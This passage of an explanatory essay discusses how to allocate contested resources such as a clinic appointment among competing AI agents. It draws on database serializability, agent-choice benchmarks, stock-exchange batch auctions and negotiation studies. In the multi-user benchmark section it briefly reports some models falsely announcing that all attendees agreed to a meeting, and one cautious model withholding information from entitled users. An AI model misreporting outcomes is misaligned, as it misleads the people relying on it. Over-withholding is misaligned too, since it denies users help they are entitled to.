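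The strict version of the guarantee, which the paper calls cognitive serializability, requires that everything the agent relied on still hold at a single moment and keep holding until the commit is durable. For documents, the paper separates content from applicability. A certificate's text may be unchanged even though its issuer has withdrawn it. At the clinic, Ana's referral letter might be intact after her doctor had cancelled the referral. The strict version would then reject the booking, while a check of the letter's text alone would allow it.

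A weaker version accepts changes if the proposed action is still acceptable under current conditions. When changed evidence or policy affected a fifth of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1 per cent of all transactions and the weaker one 92.8 per cent. The extra checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible compared with an agent's reasoning time.

The paper's evidence for safety contains an inconsistency. The paper reports that the prototype handled all 28 test scenarios correctly. In one of them, an agent orders 60 units when 45 are already on order and the limit is 80. The theory section uses the same numbers as an example of an order the system must reject, since 105 exceeds 80. But the results section reports that the weaker version approved the order every time and counts this as correct, so either the report or the prototype is wrong.

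Even a flawless version of the prototype does not determine whether Ana or Ben should get the slot if both have current urgent referrals and both assistants have valid authority to book. The prototype takes its locks only when a finished proposal arrives, so Ben's assistant gets the lock on the slot at second 25 and commits. When Ana's proposal arrives at second 40, the system rejects it because the slot is no longer free, even though her referral is still current and her assistant still has authority to book.

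Authority here means permission to act, and two people can both have permission to take the same thing. The clinic could instead issue a single permit for 15:00, but then whoever issued it would have chosen between the patients.

*When AI Agents Commit* also proves that if two situations look identical to the system but an action is valid in only one of them, no protocol can approve the action without risking a mistake. This limit applies well beyond permits, including to priority. If the inputs show two valid referrals but no degree of urgency, the system must treat a case in which Ana is sicker the same as one in which Ben is. The paper states that its guarantee "does not establish semantic truth", so the system could not detect an exaggerated referral either.

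### Models that take the first offer

An agent's language model can introduce an order of its own, whatever the database does. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain from a purchase is

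U = V·F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows its instructions should compare offers, since a later one may be cheaper or a better fit.

Most agents hardly compared the proposals they received. The first proposal to arrive won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. In that case, the mildest, the first proposal won 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold difference. Some models always accepted the first proposal without waiting for another.

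The market's rules gave early proposals no priority, but the models favoured them anyway, which rewarded businesses for fast replies rather than good offers. If a clinic's AI receptionist had the same habit, it would give Ben the appointment because his request arrived first, even if the database allowed it to wait for Ana's. The size of the effect at a clinic is uncertain, however, because the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and were choosing between sellers rather than patients.

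The order in which businesses appeared in search results mattered much less. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different positions, the leading models chose each about equally often. In a larger test, *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and repeated each task with the options swapped. Five small open-weight models picked the hotel listed first 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 generally responded to the hotels' features but still had milder position biases, including a few Qwen3 models that chose the first hotel only about 20 per cent of the time.

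*PriceBench* shows all the options at once, so it tests listing order rather than arrival time. The two studies suggest that the big advantage comes from the model accepting an offer before others have arrived, not from reading it at the top of a list. If so, an operator could reduce that advantage by collecting proposals and showing them to the model together, though neither study tested this.

It would not make the models agree on which option is best, either. Kireyev found that, on identical tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they favoured low prices or high quality. A clinic that asked a model to pick the more deserving patient, with no further guidance, might get a different answer after switching to another supplier's model.

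### One assistant with several users

Ana and Ben could also share an assistant, which would then have no single principal. Most language models are poorly prepared for this, because their training and message formats assume one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated workplaces in which several people instruct one assistant. Each person has a role and an authority level from 1 to 10. The assistant receives all their messages in a single user role, labelled by sender.

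In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new product, while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The assistant has to accept the instructions that are valid under the company's goals and hierarchy, and refuse the rest. If A is the set it accepts and V the valid set, its score is

F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

If only the executive's instruction is valid and the assistant accepts both, it scores 2/3, or 66.7 on the scale Yang and colleagues use. They also measured whether the models carried out the valid instructions, and whether the models could schedule a meeting that suited every required attendee.

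| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Scheduling a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0 |

Almost every model carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent. Scheduling meetings was harder still. Even GLM-5.3 failed one time in five, and some weaker models announced that everyone had agreed on a time although a participant had said it was impossible.

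These scores measure how well a model applies a ranking that it has been given. Yang and colleagues express the assistant's task as choosing the permitted action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Here Uᵢ is the benefit to user i, and wᵢ is a weight that someone outside the model specifies. If whoever loses the appointment gets no benefit, Ana should get it when her weight times her benefit exceeds Ben's weight times his. If the weights are equal and the benefits take no account of medical need, the two outcomes tie, and the formula gives no basis for choosing either patient, even to a model that follows it perfectly.

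In the conflict scenario, the weights are based on seniority. Yang and colleagues call this "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that it could reinforce existing power inequalities. Seniority would be a poor basis for allocating medical appointments, because a hospital director due for a routine check would outrank a junior employee with an urgent referral.

Moving the ranking out of the model makes it more dependable but doesn't resolve conflicts between users of equal rank. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) puts separate software around the model to enforce permissions and priorities, which improved instruction-following accuracy on Muses-Bench by up to 48.9 percentage points. Its formal model requires the assistant to satisfy the core goals of every user at the highest authority level present. If Ana and Ben share that level and both insist on 15:00, no action meets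 the requirement. CoAgent's assumption also fails when two instructions that each make sense alone cannot both succeed.

A shared assistant has one clear advantage over two separate ones, because it can consider both requests before it acts. *Worse Together* (2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single agent that coordinates for everyone, when the users' requests compete for shared resources. According to its subtitle, performance breaks down in the teams with separate agents, which gives the clinic a reason to coordinate bookings centrally. But the paper mainly measures the outcome for the group. If the group's total is the same whether Ana or Ben gets the 15:00 slot, that measure can't be used to decide which of them should get it.

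The coordinator also has to learn both patients' needs without revealing either patient's to the other. Yang and colleagues tested this too, with users who pretended to have permission or pressed the assistant for confidential information. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An assistant that cautious might withhold Ana's referral from both Ben and the receptionist who needs it.

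## Deciding between claims before the commit

Without a clever assistant to weigh them, the clinic can still collect both Ana's referral and Ben's check-up request, choose between them by a published allocation rule, and use a serializable database transaction only to record the choice. First-committer-wins combines choosing and recording, because the claim that commits first is the one that wins.

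### A hold, a window and one commit

Suppose the clinic's rule for 15:00 is that the most urgent request wins, and a draw decides between equally urgent ones. Assistants must now file claims instead of writing a name into the holder field, and the first claim opens a 60-second window for others.

| Second | Event | What the database records |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Ben's assistant files a claim | Ben, routine check; 15:00 on hold until second 84 |
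| 30 | Ana's assistant files a claim | Ana, urgent referral |
| 84 | The clinic's program applies the rule | Ana as holder; window closed; the reason |
| 85 | The program sends its answers | both answers sent |

The hold stops anyone else, such as a receptionist, from booking the slot while claims come in. It is ordinary data with an expiry time, like the "busy-tentative" status in HL7's format, rather than a database lock. A lock lasting 60 seconds would make other programs wait, and it would disappear if the program holding it crashed. With a hold, each step is a separate transaction that takes milliseconds.

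Only the clinic's program writes the holder's name, so Ana's and Ben's assistants no longer race to do it. Ana would still win if her claim arrived at second 70.

The stored reason should list the claims the program compared, the version of the rule, and the result of any draw. Ben receives the part that doesn't identify Ana, and he can contest it. For example, his doctor may have sent an urgent referral that the clinic failed to record, or the program may have applied last month's rule. If he is right, the clinic would normally offer him the next free appointment, since Ana is now relying on hers. A patient who loses under first-committer-wins has much less to dispute, because the only true explanation is that somebody else's transaction committed first.

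A dishonest clinic could repeat a random draw until it liked the result and then store only the last number. A clinic can remove this suspicion by announcing beforehand that it will use a random number that an outside body publishes after the window closes.

### Why the rule still needs serializability

Suppose Cleo also has an urgent referral, and her assistant files a claim at the last moment. The assistant's transaction checks that the window is open and adds a row for Cleo. Meanwhile, the clinic's program has read the list of claims before Cleo's appears in it, and is about to name Ana and close the window. The two transactions write different rows, so snapshot isolation lets both commit. Cleo's assistant has confirmation that her claim arrived in time, but nobody considered it.

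This is the same write skew that left a hospital shift without a doctor. The program read the claims before Cleo's was there, so its transaction comes before hers in the precedence graph. Her assistant read "open" before the program wrote "closed", so her transaction also comes before the program's. These two orderings form a cycle, which a serializable database has to break by aborting one of the transactions. If it aborts the program's, the program starts again and includes Cleo. If it aborts Cleo's, her assistant tries again and learns that the window has closed. A clinic whose database offers only snapshot isolation can get the same protection by making every claim update a counter in the window's row, so that both transactions write to the same row.

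If the clinic's program is slow, a backup copy may start, and both copies may hold a draw between two urgent patients. One copy could then confirm Ana and the other Cleo. Serializability prevents this because the later copy finds the window closed and stops. Commit order then determines which draw counts, but this is harmless as long as neither copy's speed depends on whom it drew.

### Races on the stock exchange

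Stock exchanges use the order of processing both to keep their records consistent and to decide which conflicting claim wins. Most use a continuous limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell shares, and their computers process incoming messages one at a time in order of receipt. This fully meets the standards of concurrency control, because the exchange actually processes messages serially rather than just producing a result that matches a serial order.

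Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design is flawed all the same. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell shares at a certain price, and public news then makes them worth more. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while others rush to buy at the old price, a practice known as sniping. If N equally fast firms react to the news, chance puts one message first, and the firm that made the offer loses with probability

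(N − 1) / N

With ten firms, that is 90 per cent. Firms that post offers recover these losses by quoting worse prices to everyone, and all of them spend heavily to be slightly faster.

The proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then finds one price at which supply meets demand. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in Taiwan dollars. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 and more at lower prices, while sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and more at higher prices. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, and 30 remain for sale. The sequence in which orders arrived within the interval doesn't matter.

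If one firm is faster than another by a time δ and each interval lasts τ, the difference matters only when news breaks in the last δ of an interval. For news at a random moment, the chance of that is

δ / τ

A lead of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) in an interval of a tenth of a second would matter once in 10,000 times. The rest of the time, firms that want the same underpriced shares would have to bid against each other.

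Researchers had trouble measuring the races because an order book, like a database, doesn't record failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted a race when several firms went for the same offer at almost the same time and some failed.

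An average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random variations in the exchange's computers. So although the exchange meant to apply strict arrival order, that order didn't always decide the winner.

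The races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. An average race was worth only about £2, but total race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of all trading outside the races. The effective spread, which measures what investors pay to trade immediately, was just over 3 basis points. Dividing race profits by the spread gives an estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated that total from one exchange, and the 17 per cent is a prediction about a design that London had not tried.

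### Taiwan's switch, and what exchanges did next

The closest thing to a test is the Taiwan Stock Exchange's move in the opposite direction, from batch auctions every five seconds to continuous trading, on 23 March 2020. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that afterwards the volume of standing offers more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a stake in the answer, but these are real benefits if the switch caused them.

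The start of the pandemic makes that hard to judge, so Indriawan and colleagues compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with Korean ones over several periods. They found that losses to better-timed trades rose, as the theory predicts, while the other costs of posting offers fell. The first effect was larger for heavily traded shares, which became more expensive to trade, while the two effects cancelled out for less active shares. Prices did not clearly become more or less accurate. The case for batches is thus strongest where many firms compete.

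Trading volume also rose in Taiwan, which suits an exchange that earns money from each trade. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, identify a stronger motive. American exchanges charge an average of only $0.0001 a share for ordinary trades, but they also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. In 2015 the three main exchange groups took in between $675 million and $790 million from these services. In the paper's model, a single exchange that adopted batches would gain customers and could charge for the improvement. Once others copied it, competition would push fees back down, and the income from selling speed would disappear. The established exchanges therefore all do better if none of them adopts batches.

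Some have started anyway, on a small scale. Cboe, an exchange operator, launched short auctions in Europe in 2015 and later in the United States, according to Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global*. The American auctions last 100 milliseconds and give larger orders priority over earlier ones (Cboe, 2025). Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* reports that their volume doubled in 2025. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reports in its *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) that frequent batch auctions grew from 3.1 per cent of EU share turnover in 2022 to 6.2 per cent in 2025, and to 7.9 per cent in the last quarter of that year.

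These auctions run alongside continuous trading, where the races continue, so they differ somewhat from the reform that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. Many orders in the auctions also take their price from the continuous market. ESMA is concerned that such reference prices could become less reliable if too much trading moves away from the venues that form them. In *Less is more for EU's equity market structure reforms*, Dalley replies on behalf of Cboe that its auctions form their own prices and display them throughout.

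### Appointments without a race

An exchange that stops rewarding speed can allocate by price instead, but public offices usually can't. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes resellers whose software books free appointments as soon as they appear. People paid up to $500 for a slot at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai, and up to 50 times the official price to see a doctor at prestigious Chinese hospitals. The resellers book under a false name, find a customer, cancel, and immediately rebook under the customer's name, so a first-come, first-served system ends up giving appointments to whoever pays the resellers.

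Their alternative is a longer version of the clinic's window. The office collects applications for, say, a day and allocates the slots that evening, by lottery if there are too few. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's lottery. Economists would call both systems serial dictatorships, in which people take turns choosing from what is left. They differ only in whether speed or chance sets the order.

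Hakimov and colleagues show that removing the advantage of speed isn't enough. If four patients apply once each for one slot and a reseller enters 96 false names, the reseller wins 96 per cent of the time. The office must therefore check identities when people arrive and prevent winners from passing slots on. A reseller can then only apply in a customer's real name, which the customer could do for free. In laboratory experiments with the new system, fewer than 20 per cent of would-be resellers were still entering the market by the final round, and they made no profit. The applicants were better off whether slots were scarce or plentiful. The office also learns how many people wanted an appointment, which it can't see when a booking site shows no free slots.

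### What each rule needs to know

A window gives the clinic time to apply a rule, but it works with any rule. The possible rules differ in what the clinic has to find out and in how people can cheat.

| Rule | Information it needs | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | each person's urgency, on one scale | exaggerate, or find a lenient doctor |
| Prior entitlement | earlier promises and reservations | reserve early and hoard, or backdate a promise |
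| Authority | who holds which role | inflate or borrow a role |
| Payment | what each person offers | buy in order to resell |
| Lottery | who is eligible, and that each enters once | enter under several names |
| Negotiation between agents | each agent's proposals | open with extreme demands, then refuse to move |
| Referral to a person | whatever that person asks for | lobby, or pick a sympathetic judge |

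A lottery requires the least information about the claims, while ranking them by need requires the most, and somebody has to produce that information. Payment makes sense on an exchange, where traders aim to make money, but at the clinic the amount people would pay would reflect their wealth as well as their need. IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021) notes that governments give out administrative appointments free to ensure equal access.

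"Authority" can mean seniority, which is no reason to see a patient first, or the power to decide who gets the 15:00 appointment. If the doctor in charge of the clinic has that power, following the rule means referring the case to a person. A person can notice facts that forms don't record, but can't settle a race every minute for each of 100 shares. A clinic with two or three disputes a day could have a person decide them, at least when its rule leaves the case open.

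The rules also work well together. Prior entitlement can determine whether the slot is free, the remaining claims can be ranked by need, and a draw can break ties between equal claims.

### Agents that negotiate

Negotiation appeals to people who build AI agents because nobody has to rank the claims beforehand. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated power grid. One agent's objective was to keep costs down while grid electricity was expensive, so it asked to run two diesel generators at full power and drain two batteries. The other's objective was to keep reserves for an emergency, so it asked for the generators to stay off and the batteries to charge. Both agents used the same language model, and neither revealed its objective to the other.

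The agents tried to agree in three ways. They bargained directly, they worked through a mediator that was itself a language model, or they followed a fixed procedure. In the procedure, each agent i proposes settings xᵢ in each round, and a program announces the weighted average

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

The agents' weights start out equal. After that, an agent's weight is the distance of its opening proposal from the last average, divided by the distance of its current proposal from that same average. An agent that moves closer to the average gains influence over the next one. If the agents haven't agreed after ten rounds, the last average becomes the decision.

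Over 20 trials of each method, the agents scored as follows, where 1 is an agent's ideal result and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference. Direct bargaining left the least room for improving one agent's result without harming the other's, but its outcomes varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made outcomes steadier and fairer, meaning that the two agents gave up similar amounts, but somewhat less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness clearly, since the gap between the agents' averages was widest with the mediator, at 0.12. Large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the finding depends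 on the individual trials.

The procedure can reward exaggerated opening demands, a weakness this test couldn't expose. Suppose one agent wants 10 units and the other wants none. Honest opening demands give an average of 5. If the first agent asks for 20 instead, the average is 10, exactly what it wanted, and any later concession counts as flexibility. In the simulation, both agents had already asked for the most the equipment allowed, so neither could exaggerate. Agents working for rival companies often could, and the exaggeration would be hard to detect because their objectives are private.

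Unlike a battery, which can run at half power, a doctor's appointment can't be divided between Ana and Ben. Their assistants could still make a useful trade if tomorrow morning would suit Ben just as well. If both insist on 15:00, bargaining would favour Ben because he would lose less if the negotiation failed, much as it favoured the trumpeter in Braithwaite's example.

### Delay, exaggeration and late claims

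The length of the window should depend on how much harm a delay would do. A one-minute wait hardly matters for an appointment next week, but it is too long for one that starts in two minutes. The window also has to be much longer than the differences in access time that the clinic wants to ignore. With fixed one-minute windows, an assistant that was 20 seconds slower than its rival would miss the rival's window one time in three. With day-long windows, it would do so about one time in 4,300.

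The clinic's window avoids this by starting with the first claim, so a 20-second difference never matters. But a fast assistant could claim a slot the moment it appears and win a minute later, before most patients had noticed it. It would be safer for the clinic to announce the time in advance, for example by releasing the week's appointments at 8:00 and accepting claims until noon.

Dalley describes auctions that close at a random moment, which prevents traders from planning to act at the very end. The clinic can achieve much the same by keeping claims secret until the window closes, because Ben's assistant then gains nothing from waiting to see Ana's claim. Neither measure helps people who just miss the cut-off, such as a patient who falls ill a minute later, so the clinic needs to keep a few appointments back for them.

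Exaggerated need is harder to deal with. The clinic can accept only referrals it can look up instead of taking an assistant's word, but doctors may exaggerate too. It could compare how often each practice marks referrals urgent, or limit each practice's urgent referrals per month, so that a false one uses up a place a sicker patient might need. If nearly everyone exaggerates anyway, most claims will tie and the rule will become a lottery. That would hurt the sickest patients, though it still wouldn't reward a fast connection.

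### Who may set the rule

Ana's and Ben's assistants may come from different companies, neither of which can give the other orders. The clinic can still decide between their claims because both assistants have to go through its records to get the appointment. It needs only a common format for claims and a database that rejects bookings made any other way, without access to either assistant's internal workings.

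An arbiter can only decide between claims that it records. In the United States, 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trade the same shares, so a batch auction at one does not prevent races at the others. The two engineers whose agents rewrite the same files have no arbiter. They could agree on a rule before the agents start, or name a person to settle disputes. Until they do, it is safest for the agents to stop and ask both engineers when their changes conflict, because a rule chosen by one engineer's agent would be just another demand from that engineer.

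If someone owns the contested thing, the owner is the natural choice to set the rule, within the law and any promises already made. Claimants should not set their own priority, though Yugabyte lets outside applications do so. The choice also should not fall by default to the programmer who picked a concurrency setting.

Owning a system doesn't guarantee good judgment about its rules. Exchanges own their order books, and they profit from the race for speed. A booking company that sold faster access to its site would face the same temptation. Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators need not impose a design on exchanges. A modest push might be enough, such as a short period in which nobody may copy the first exchange to adopt batches. It is reasonable to ask more of a public clinic, namely that doctors advise on urgency, that patients can read the rule, and that the clinic settles the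 rule before anyone knows whom it will favour in a particular case.

### When commit order is good enough

Most of a clinic's transactions don't require deciding between claims before the commit, because a program whose transaction aborts can try again and nobody loses anything. The same is true of bookings when plenty of equally good appointments remain. Commit order is also acceptable for a scarce slot when the bookings meet the conditions for a fair queue.

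Even where claims differ, a window may not justify the delay. Suppose one booking in 50 attracts a second claim within a minute, and half of those later claims are more urgent. A one-minute window then delays 100 bookings for each decision the rule improves. That delay is reasonable for the last appointment before a long weekend, but not for routine blood tests on a quiet Tuesday. The clinic could keep first-committer-wins for the blood tests and open a window only for the few appointments that urgent patients are likely to need.
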